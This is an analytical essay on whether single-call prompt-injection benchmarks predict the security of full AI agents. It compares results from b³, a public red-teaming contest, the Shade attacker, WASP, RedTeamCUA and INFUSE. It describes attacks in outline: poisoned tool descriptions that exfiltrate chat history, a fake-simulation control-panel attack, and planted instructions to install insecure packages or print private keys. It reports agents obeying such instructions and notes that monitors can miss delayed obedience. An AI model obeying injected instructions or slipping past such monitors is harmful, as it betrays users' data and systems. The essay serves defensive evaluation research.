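One of the best-known examples of this problem in computer science comes from security. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of attack, for the US military research agency DARPA. The laboratory generated artificial traffic meant to resemble that of an Air Force base and mixed attacks into it. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the evaluators had not shown that their background traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that cause false alarms. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later found that some values in the packet headers appeared only in the attack traffic, so a detector could do well by recognizing a by-product of the simulation.

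Ten years after McHugh's critique, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) reported that network operators rarely used machine learning to detect unusual activity, despite a great deal of research on it. Sommer and Paxson blamed, among other things, the serious consequences of errors, the variety of real traffic and the lack of good test data. The consequences of errors are easy to underestimate from a test. A detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless connections may look accurate, but on a network with ten million such connections a day, it raises 10,000 false alarms. These critics did not calculate a correlation between test and field results, so their work shows how a security benchmark can mislead, but not how often.

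The results for image recognition are more encouraging. For years, researchers measured progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using the same test images. Many suspected that their models had become specialized to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran existing models on it.

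Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same, and gains on the old test usually came with larger gains on the new one. If researchers had merely been tuning their models to the old images, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones, which affected all the models in a similar way.

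### Why the order can survive when the size does not

*Do effect sizes in psychology laboratory experiments mean anything in reality* argues that laboratory effect sizes matter mainly if they predict effects in the real world, and that they don't do so reliably. Rankings can hold even when scores change a lot, because two tests put models in the same order whenever a higher score on one always means a higher score on the other.

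Suppose attacks succeed against models A, B and C in 1%, 5% and 20% of attempts. The table shows two hypothetical ways a new setting could change these rates. In the first, the setting multiplies the odds of success by five for every model. In the second, it multiplies the odds by ten for model A and does not change them for B and C.

| Model | Rate in the test | Odds rise fivefold for all models | Odds rise tenfold for A only |
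|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| B | 5.0% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| C | 20.0% | 55.6% | 20.0% |

In the first case, the ranking is right even though all the rates are wrong. In the second, two of the three rates are right, but a company that chose A for its low score has picked the wrong model. A harder set of photographs seems to resemble the first case, since it lowers the accuracy of nearly all image classifiers. A new scaffold could resemble the second if it works well with one developer's model and poorly with another's.

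The ImageNet comparison is closer to a buyer's problem than the psychology comparisons, because Recht and colleagues ran the same models on two tests. Anderson, Mitchell and their colleagues compared different effects, which is more like asking whether the payloads that work best in one test also work best in another. But the ImageNet models covered several years of progress and differed widely in accuracy. A company usually chooses among a few recent models with similar scores, so a small disturbance can change their ranking.

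The company can also choose the wrong model even when the rank correlation is high. If two tests rank ten models identically except that the top two are swapped, Spearman's coefficient is still 0.99, but the company would choose the second-best model. How much this matters depends on the gap between those two models, which the coefficient doesn't measure.

### Experiments without an attacker

In most of these comparisons, nobody was trying to make the laboratory result fail. Supermarket cashiers don't try to make peer effects disappear, and photographs don't change in response to the classifier. Intrusion detection does have real adversaries, but the attacks in the DARPA data were fixed in advance.

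Prompt injection attackers can look for the cases where a test result doesn't hold. Suppose a model's good test score holds for 86% of entry points and fails for the other 14%, the same share as Mitchell's reversed effects. For an attack through a random entry point, the score would be misleading about one time in seven. But if an attacker can try ten entry points, and the failures are independent, the chance that the score fails for at least one is 1 − 0.86^10, or about 78%. The record from psychology and economics therefore gives little reason to believe that an attack success rate will stay below a limit.

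In other respects, people who test AI agents have an easier job than social scientists. A company can often test the exact model version it will deploy, while the students in a laboratory are rarely the people whose behavior the researcher wants to predict. Coppock and Green found no social scientists who had systematically varied one feature at a time between the laboratory and the field. Most of the laboratory and field studies they paired differed in participants, treatment and outcome at once, so any agreement between two results could have been a coincidence. Someone testing an agent can keep the model, task and payload the same, change only the scaffold or the entry point, and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

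## Why might testing single model calls be enough?

A prompt injection can affect a model only when the model reads it. If testers can reproduce exactly what the model reads then, they may not need to run the rest of the agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal argument and a benchmark. The team, from the security company Lakera, ETH Zürich and the UK AI Security Institute, calls the model inside an agent its "backbone".

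### An agent as a series of separate calls

Bazinska and colleagues define an agent as a model, m, surrounded by four functions. An input function turns the user's request I into the first context C₁, which contains messages and tool definitions. The model turns each context into an output, which can be text, a tool call or both. A processing function runs the tools and builds the next context:

C₁ = input(I)

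Oₜ = m(Cₜ)

Cₜ₊₁ = process(Oₜ, Cₜ, t)

After each output, a stopping function checks whether the job is finished. When it is, an output function prepares the final answer. Everything except m belongs to the scaffold.

The argument rests on the equation Oₜ = m(Cₜ), in which the output depends only on the current context. The model keeps no memory between calls. After the checklist agent opens the vendor checklist, that step can affect the model's next output only because the scaffold includes the tool call in the next context. Some services store parts of earlier computations to save time, but they could produce the same outputs from the full context. Long-term memory also fits the equation, because a stored note can't influence the model until the scaffold copies it into a context.

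If two agents send the same context to the same model, the model is as likely to produce a given output for one agent as for the other, however much the agents differ otherwise. A tester who has the context in which the model reads the poisoned checklist can repeat that call without a vendor database, an email server or a user. If the attack needs two calls, one to fetch the bank details and one to email them, the tester can repeat each separately.

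Bazinska and colleagues call such a reconstructed call a threat snapshot. It contains the context before the attack, a function that inserts the payload, and a function that scores the output from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the attacker's goal. In one snapshot, a user asks a desktop assistant for the weekend weather in Rome. The attacker wrote the weather tool's description and wants the model to copy the user's chat history into the "notes" field of its tool call. The score measures how much of the history ends up there.

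Besides saving money, snapshots give every model the same text at the same point, so a weak model can't look safe merely because it failed to reach the payload. They also separate a model's weaknesses from ordinary software flaws, such as a badly set permission. Because each test is short, testers can put more effort into writing good attacks, which Bazinska and colleagues consider the most important part of a realistic test.

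### The b³ benchmark

Their benchmark, b³ (short for "backbone breaker benchmark"), has ten invented applications, including a travel planner, a code reviewer and a legal assistant. Six use indirect attacks, and in the other four the attacker types the attack into the chat. Each application comes in three versions. The first has minimal security instructions. The second has more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless text around the payload. The third is the first version with the same model added as a judge.

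To collect attacks, the team recruited 947 users for an online game. The game assigned each player one of seven models and let them move up a level when an attack scored above 75 out of 100. Players produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. The team reran the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven attacks with the highest average scores for each application and level, 210 in total. The benchmark runs each application's 21 attacks on all three of its versions, five times each, for 3,150 scores per model.

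The model's vulnerability score is the average of these scores:

V(m) = (1/|T|) Σᵢₗ (1/|Aᵢ|) Σₐ (1/N) Σₖ sₖ(a, i, l)

Here T is the set of 30 snapshots (application i at level l), Aᵢ is the set of 21 attacks on application i, N is the number of repetitions (five), and sₖ is the score of attack a on the k-th repetition. A buyer can also calculate V for a subset of the snapshots, such as those with tools. An attack that extracts part of a secret gets a partial score, so V is not an attack success rate, and a model with a V of 0.25 has not necessarily obeyed a quarter of the attacks.

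The value of V depends heavily on who wrote the attacks. The 210 selected attacks scored 0.56 on average, while the weaker set the team released publicly scored 0.18. Some of this gap exists because the team picked the 210 for their high scores. Still, a developer who tested a model only with the public set could easily get a reassuring score that is little evidence of how the model would fare against skilled attackers.

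The ranking of models was more stable than that. It did not change when Bazinska and colleagues excluded each attack from the score of the model it had originally targeted, and it changed little when they counted only the best attack on each snapshot. As a harder check, they wrote ten new snapshots with similar entry points but different applications and goals, and had GPT-4.1 adapt the attacks to them. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the original. When GPT-4.1 adapted the same attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was only 0.57. The team concluded that the quality of the attacks affects the ranking more than the choice of scenarios does.

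These two correlations are less certain than they look. According to the paper, about 97% of random rankings would have a correlation below 0.75, and about 90% would have one below 0.57. Those percentages fit a comparison of seven models, whereas with 34 models a correlation of 0.57 would almost never arise by chance. The paper's confidence intervals for V may also be too narrow for a buyer's purposes, because they reflect only the variation between repetitions of the same attack, not how results would vary with other attacks.

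The team tested 34 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Most models that could reason before answering had lower vulnerability scores when they did, but the very small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano did not. Larger models were not meaningfully safer than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off, and only modestly safer when it was on. More capable models tended to be safer, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th. b³ does not measure whether a safe model is also good at the user's task.

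Closed models generally outperformed models with public weights, but developers often put filters around closed models that customers can't remove. Bazinska and colleagues point out that the benchmark may therefore be comparing a model plus its filters with a model alone. The ranking also depended on the kind of attack, for example whether the attacker wanted a tool call or a misleading answer, so the team advises developers to choose a model using the snapshots closest to their own application.

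### Does a weak model mean a weak agent?

Bazinska and colleagues defend testing single calls by arguing that "LLMs weak in single-step settings will be weak in multi-step scenarios". They say this gives a lower bound on the system's security. That wording is confusing. If their inference is right, the agent is at least as easy to attack as the single call, which is a lower bound on its vulnerability.

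It is reasonable to infer from single model calls whether an attack on an agent is possible. If an attacker can get a payload into the context that was tested, and the scaffold carries out whatever the model requests, an attack that succeeds on the single call will sometimes succeed on the agent. More steps only give the attacker more options. But if the scaffold refuses the request, the agent can be much safer than its model.

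Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome show how large this effect can be. The table gives attack success rates for the same models with and without the improved safeguards.

| Model | Model only | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |

The product's rates can clearly be lower than the model-only rates. Opus 4.5 came first in both conditions, so the model-only rates did work as a guide to the safest model. Haiku 4.5 fell from second place to last, but with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per figure, the small differences among the bottom three could be chance.

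An agent can also be easier to attack than a single model call because it may read many pages. If each poisoned page has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 such pages succeeds.

For attacks that need several steps, the paper's appendix proposes scoring each step as a snapshot and taking the lowest score as the risk of the whole chain. Its example is a trading system in which one agent reads the web and writes reports, and another trades shares based on them. An attacker has to get an instruction into the report and then get the trading agent to obey it. Bazinska and colleagues call the lowest score a lower bound because the attacker might also succeed in other ways. But for this chain alone it is closer to an upper bound, since two independent steps that each succeed half the time both succeed only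 a quarter of the time. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than the proposed figure.

The formal argument is correct in principle. When testers use snapshots, the condition in the reweighting formula described earlier is the entire context, so the formula's main assumption must be true. A tester who knew how often an agent reached every possible context, and how the model responded in each, could calculate the agent's behavior exactly. But no tester can cover more than a tiny share of those contexts, so predicting an agent's behavior from the benchmark requires assuming that its 30 snapshots resemble the rest.

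The contexts an agent reaches also depend on its model, because each output becomes part of the next context. For a chain of snapshots, Bazinska and colleagues suggest writing the model's earlier replies in advance, as they would look during a successful attack. A model that would have refused at the start may then face a history in which it has already complied twice. The test shows how the model responds to that history, but the agent might almost never reach it. Kurakin and colleagues reduced this problem by having each model produce its own history before they inserted the payload.

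Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that the scaffold is crucial in real agents, for example because it can restrict which actions are allowed, and that a snapshot can't show how likely a search system is to retrieve the poisoned document. They also call for research on how attacks spread beyond a single step. Their appendix compares b³ with AgentDojo, InjecAgent and two other benchmarks, but only by features such as the number of models and the kinds of attack. They do not check whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order, so the paper contains no direct evidence that b³ scores predict the results of full agents.

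### A public contest with longer histories

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe used the same basic design with longer and more varied histories. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved using tools such as email or shopping services, 15 writing code, and eight operating a graphical interface.

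Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across the 13 models. They also varied by setting, at 4.8% for tools, 3.1% for graphical interfaces and 2.5% for code. Dziemian and colleagues think coding attacks may have failed more often because those transcripts came from real coding sessions and looked more like the models' safety training data. If realism does have this effect, a test with artificial transcripts could make a model look weaker than it is in use. Participants also spread their effort unevenly, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

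Dziemian and colleagues read their results as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability during a single turn, because contestants knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. The b³ team reads its scores in nearly the opposite way, although both tests attack a model at one point in an agent's work. Neither reading gives a strict limit. Actual rates may be lower than the contest's, partly because the organizers asked developers to turn off their filters. But the contest also reflects the skill of a fairly small group, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. More skilled attackers could do better, and the contest did not include attacks that unfold over several turns.

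After the contest, the organizers chose 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all 13 models and two other models. Success rates were much higher than in the contest because every attack had already worked at least once. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with a 2.5% success rate, and the Claude models as a group stayed ahead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model by a wide margin, now did better (45%) than Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). Kimi K2 did better with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%), as most models had on b³.

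Attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones but poorly in the other direction. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), concludes that an attacker who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. That conclusion is a little too strong for 44 attacks, especially since contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which makes transfer look easier. The organizers also ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed on a second try even against the model they had originally broken.

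One type of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. It tells the model that it is inside a simulation and presents a fake control panel. This is good evidence that model-level tests are useful, because an attack that works in so many contexts will probably work in some that nobody has tested. But such attacks may be unusual. Bazinska and colleagues found that the quality of the b³ attacks fell substantially when GPT-4.1 adapted them to new applications. A successful attack on a model is therefore a better guide to whether some attack will work on an agent than to how often attacks will work. All of these transfers were also from one model-level test to another, so the results don't include the effects of an agent's scaffold.

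### Newer scores on the contest's benchmark

Gray Swan has kept adding attacks from later contests to the benchmark. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that worked on many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% against Claude Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

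Opus 5 had scored 2.0% in July, according to figures Schneier quotes. Its rate more than doubled in two months, probably because Anthropic's September results include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The September tests also let some requests pass to another model, which may have contributed. Anyone who compared one model's July score with another's September score could easily rank the two models wrongly.

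Anthropic also reports that models do worse on the benchmark if contestants targeted them, because many of the attacks are tailored to those models, so it left them out of its comparison. Another difficulty is that Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while other developers' public services may include some.

In the September tests, some Fable 5.1 runs also used a second model. When Fable 5.1's filters for cybersecurity or biology block a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. This happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs on the benchmark and in about half of its coding runs. Switching made little visible difference to the score, with one successful attack in the 1,653 runs that switched models and four in the 5,471 that did not. But m in the formal definition of an agent now stands for a service that chooses between models, and a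 buyer who gets Fable 5.1 without this fallback is not using the m that Gray Swan tested.

Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also reports results from Shade, an automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer Claude models with 200 attempts per scenario. The table compares Shade's success rates with those on the benchmark. The last column shows results after Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions.

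| Model | Benchmark in July, within 15 attempts | Benchmark in September, within 15 attempts | Shade, per attempt | Shade with probes, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | not reported | 0.30% | 0.09% |

The benchmark ranks Fable 5.1 as safest, followed by Opus 5 and then Sonnet 5, and Shade reverses that order. The probes lowered all three models' attack success rates without changing which was safest, so changing the attacker affected the ranking more than adding a safeguard did. One possible reason for the reversal is that Fable 5.1 passed many coding requests to Opus 4.8, and an attacker trained on earlier Claude models may be especially good at breaking an older one. Shade also attacks only coding agents, while the benchmark includes other tools and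 graphical interfaces. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts on the benchmark's coding scenarios.

OpenAI's models show a similar disagreement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in the company's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol is the least robust of the three in these tests, but the most robust on Gray Swan's benchmark in the July results that Schneier quotes. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the newer GPT-6 Sol as 97.13% robust to indirect attacks and 99.99% robust to direct ones, so even a developer's own score depends on which kind of attack it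 tests.

These scores also go out of date quickly. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9, about ten weeks after the September card. A company that had chosen Fable 5.1 for a coding agent because of its benchmark score would soon have had to decide whether to upgrade, with little time to discover that Shade broke the model about 30 times as often as it broke Sonnet 5.

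## What lies between a model obeying an injected instruction and harm being done?

Most model-level tests end when the model outputs a request for the action the attacker wants. In the vendor checklist example, no data has left the company at that point. For data to leave, the agent must first have opened the checklist, a step assumed in the test. It must then fetch the bank details, write a valid email and get it past any safeguards.

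### A chain of four conditions

A single payload does harm only if the agent reaches it, the model obeys it, the agent is able to carry out the action, and no safeguard stops the action. The probability of harm is therefore a product:

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(obey | reach) × P(able | obey) × P(unstopped | able)

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor takes all the earlier steps as given, so the equation doesn't require the steps to be independent. A filter that removes the payload before the model reads it lowers the first factor, and a filter that blocks the email lowers the last.

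A model-level test estimates the second factor, P(obey | reach). It puts the payload directly into the context, which sets the first factor to 1, and it ends before safeguards on the agent's actions apply. Some tests also include a little of the third factor. For example, Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gets the tool call almost exactly right.

Suppose a model obeys 20% of the payloads it reads. One company puts it in an agent that reads half of all payloads, completes 80% of the actions it attempts, and has safeguards that miss one harmful action in ten. The probability of harm per payload is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.8%. A second company puts the same model in an agent that reads every payload, completes every action it attempts, and has no safeguards, so the probability is 20%. The model's score is an upper limit on the rate of harm per payload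 if the contexts in the test resemble the agent's, but the actual rate can be much lower.

The score is a better guide to which model is safer. If the other three factors are the same for two models, the one that obeys injected instructions less often also does less harm. But these factors depend partly on the model, because models differ in how many files they open and how well they complete a task.

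### Reaching the payload

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured the first two factors separately. Each of 20 scenarios gave the agent a task with a planned sequence of three tools, such as a calendar, a contact list and a note reader. Rashidi placed the payload in the result of the first, second or third tool and kept everything else the same. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

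| Poisoned tool | Runs that reached the payload | Runs that then obeyed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |

Moving the payload from the first tool to the second cut the attack's success rate by two-thirds, mostly because the agent stopped before reaching the second tool. When the user asked about the week's meetings, for example, the agent looked at the calendar and answered without opening the contact list. The comparison was controlled, since only the payload's position changed, but it used short tasks and one old model.

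Rashidi also suggests that a payload is less persuasive when it arrives after the agent has read several harmless results. The evidence for this is much weaker. The difference between 12 of 18 and 2 of 7 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18, Fisher's exact test), and the runs that continue to a third tool may involve different kinds of tasks. Rashidi also infers from the number of tool calls that a run reached the payload, but in one scenario the agent called the tools out of order.

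Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed a payload in 100 attacked runs. But in nine of the 20 runs where the first tool carried the payload, the model called no tools, so it never saw the payload. In the other 11 it read the payload and did not act on it. That result is compatible with a true rate of obeying as high as 24%, so a company whose tasks force the model to use its tools can't assume the rate will stay at zero.

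A scaffold can also keep the model away from payloads. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace the parts of a web page that outsiders can write with labeled blanks. If the agent needs information from a blank, a separate model reads the hidden text and can return only a restricted type of answer, such as a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the planted attacks succeeded. If the labels are correct, injected instructions can't reach the main model, so they can't redirect even a model that would obey them, although a false answer could still mislead it.

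### Completing the attacker's task

Early web agents often obeyed an attacker but then failed to complete the attacker's task. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working copies of the software development site GitLab and the forum Reddit. The attacker could post an issue or a comment but could not change the rest of the page. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project and adding a stranger as its owner. The study scored separately whether the agent started to follow the attacker and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

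Evtimov and colleagues found that agents started to follow the attacker in 16% to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%, a gap they call "security by incompetence". OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures, at 85.7% and 16.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started to follow the attacker in half of cases and finished the attacker's task in 3.6%. The comparison between models is rough because different models ran in different scaffolds.

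The two measures are easy to confuse when both are called "attack success rate." *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack on WASP as successful if it merely diverts the agent from the user's task. By this looser rule, which is closer to what a model-level test measures, o1's attack success rate would be 86%. The stricter count, which is closer to harm, gives 17%.

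Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, isolated more of the steps between an injected instruction and harm. They tested computer-use agents, which look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. The agents worked on a virtual computer connected to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The injected instructions appeared only where an ordinary user of those sites could write. In early trials, GPT-4o often failed to find the poisoned page, so the researchers started the agent there in most of the 864 test cases. They used code to check whether the attack succeeded and a language model to judge whether the agent attempted it.

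GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of cases and completed it in 66.2%. The gap depended heavily on the task. Attacks on the integrity of the user's system, which often take a single command to delete a file, succeeded against GPT-4o at least 90% of the time on all three sites. Stealing a file takes several steps. No agent did so through the forum or the file-sharing site, although GPT-4o tried in 88% and 73% of cases, respectively. In the chat service, GPT-4o succeeded 30% of the time.

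Differences in ability can also make one model look safer when attempts are counted and another when completed attacks are counted. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the attacker's task 74% of the time, compared with 64% for that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But attacks succeeded less often against 3.5 Sonnet, 31% of the time compared with 43%, because it completed a smaller share of the tasks it attempted.

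### Why safety through inability fades

An agent that can't complete the attacker's task often can't complete the user's harder tasks either. Developers work to make agents better at those tasks, which also raises P(able | obey). If an attack success rate is low because the agent lacks the ability to carry out the attack, it is therefore likely to rise with the next model, unless that model also learns to refuse.

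Liao and colleagues reran 50 cases with agents starting at the beginning of the user's task, so that they had to find the poisoned page themselves. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 100% when it started at the page. For OpenAI's Operator, set to continue as if an inattentive user approved everything, the rate fell from 94% to 42%. Some decline was likely anyway, because the team had chosen these cases for their high success rates in the earlier test. But in 22 of the 25 attacks that failed against Claude, the agent either never found the page or couldn't finish the attacker's task.

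The team also inspected each run by hand and recorded how the attack failed. Their counts make it possible to estimate the factors in the chain.

| Agent | Reached the payload | Then pursued the attacker's goal | Then completed it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, checks ignored | 39 of 50 (78%) | 23 of 39 (59%) | 21 of 23 (91%) | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
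| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

Opus 4.5 pursued the attacker's goal about as readily as 3.7 Sonnet did, but it rarely got lost and almost always completed it, so attacks against it succeeded much more often. Opus 4.6 was more capable still, but in half of the cases it recognized the injection and ignored it.

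Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 have the same overall rate in the system-level test because 3.7 Sonnet reaches the poisoned pages less often but obeys the injected instructions more often when it does. A model-level test resembles the middle column, where Opus 4.6 does much better. That column is also the better guide to what would happen if a company made the poisoned pages easier to reach, for example by giving the agent a search tool. However, the selection of cases favors the newer models in this column, because the team chose attacks that had worked on older agents, including 3.7 Sonnet.

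Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found a similar case of inability in *Bad Memory*, a study of coding agents. They planted an instruction to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. GPT-5.2 never ran the installation in ten trials, while the newer GPT-5.5 ran it in eight. But GPT-5.2 had not recognized the attack. It copied the instruction into the agent's most trusted file and told the user to install the package. The attack success rate for GPT-5.2 was 0%, but a user who followed its advice would still have ended up with the insecure package.

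Limits set by the tester can lower an attack success rate just as a model's inability can. *INFUSE*, a benchmark that runs agents at a terminal, reports a rate of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest of 19 models. But many of the model's runs hit a spending cap and stopped early, and the paper warns against reading the low rate as robustness. A company that gave the model a larger budget would have little reason to expect the same result.

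Even a weak model's incompetence does not reliably prevent attacks from succeeding. In the same benchmark, the small Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of the user's tasks without an attack, but attacks on it succeeded 29.9% of the time. The benchmark's agents all act through typed commands, and a single command can be enough to do damage.

More capable models aren't necessarily easier to attack overall, either. Across models in *INFUSE*, scores on a general knowledge test had a weak negative correlation with attack success (−0.28). In the public contest described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. Greater capability raises some factors in the chain, but better training can compensate by lowering P(obey | reach), as it partly did for Opus 4.6.

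### Getting past a safeguard

How often a safeguard fails depends partly on how the model obeys. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) built 12,536 synthetic records of agents at work and trained a simple detector on them. The detector caught 88% of attacks in which the agent worked for the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent took one or two harmful steps and then returned to the user's task. One language model generated the records from written patterns, so these rates may not apply to real agents, and a better detector would presumably catch more. Still, two models that obey equally often could cause different amounts of harm behind the same safeguard.

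Real models differ in how soon they obey an injected instruction. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) measured the delay between a model reading a payload and obeying it. GPT-4o-mini usually sent the attacker's message in its very next step. DeepSeek's model sometimes finished the user's whole task first and sent the message up to 12 steps later. A monitor that checks only the first step or two after each web page would miss those later messages. A single-turn model-level test could miss them too, and would then underestimate how often the model obeys.

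### Meeting many payloads

The chain so far describes one payload. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent may process dozens of tool outputs in a task, each of which an attacker might control. If the model obeys each payload it reads with probability p, the earlier formula for independent attempts gives the chance that it obeys at least one of n payloads:

P(hijack) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

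An agent with a more robust model can still be hijacked more often if it meets more payloads. If a model obeys 2% of payloads and its agent meets 20 per task, the agent is hijacked in 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, of tasks. If another model obeys 10% but its agent meets only two per task, that agent is hijacked in 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%, of tasks.

This reversal happens only if the two agents encounter different numbers of payloads. If both encountered 20, the rates would be 33% and 88%, and the model-level order would hold. A company choosing a model for one agent is usually closer to this case of equal exposure, although a model that opens more pages will also encounter more payloads.

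The formula's weak point is its assumption that the model obeys or ignores each payload independently. Suppose the first model obeys every payload in 2% of tasks and none in the rest, perhaps because those 2% make the attacker's request look normal. Its average is still 2% per payload, but reading 20 payloads in a task is no more dangerous than reading one. At the other extreme, the model never obeys more than one payload in the same task, so its chance of obeying any of them is the sum of the chances for each.

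| How responses within a task are related | 2% per payload, 20 payloads | 10% per payload, 2 payloads |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2% | 10% |
| Independent | 33% | 19% |
| Never more than one success | 40% | 20% |

The per-payload rate is compatible with any hijack rate between the top and bottom rows. For the agent that reads 20 payloads, the highest rate is twenty times the lowest, so predicting its hijack rate also requires measuring how responses to different payloads depend on each other.

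Rashidi's data allow a rough check of whether attacks succeed independently at different positions. With the payload in one of three positions at a time, attacks succeeded in 60%, 20% and 10% of scenarios. If these successes were independent, at least one position should have worked in 71% of scenarios (1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9). At least one worked in 15 of 20, or 75%. The two figures are close, but each run contained only one payload, so the data can't show how reading one payload changes the response to the next.

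Gadgil and colleagues observed such changes across sessions of work. They planted an instruction to make every new Python file read and print the user's private key. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. The team explains that in the second session, the model saw the key-printing code in an earlier file and became less suspicious. An earlier attack can also make a model less likely to obey a later one. Claude Opus 4.7 installed the insecure package in 70% of trials when that attack came first, but in none when it came after the attempt to steal the key, which the model had refused. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the results give little support for assuming independence.

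### Do longer tasks make agents easier to hijack?

If longer tasks expose agents to more payloads, attack success should rise with task length. *INFUSE* provides some evidence on this from 40 tasks, which range from fixing a single error to building and deploying software. Models that took more steps on the clean versions of the tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. But the comparison covers only 15 models, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about zero to 0.8.

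Among runs of the same model, the correlation between run length and hijacking was approximately zero, based on 21,532 runs. If length itself made an agent easier to hijack, longer runs of the same model should usually be hijacked more often. Models that take many steps may instead share some other trait, such as a tendency to carry out every instruction they find. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as necessary parts of the job. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, while attacks succeeded in 26.3%. The paper describes the link between length and hijacking as an association, not a causal effect.

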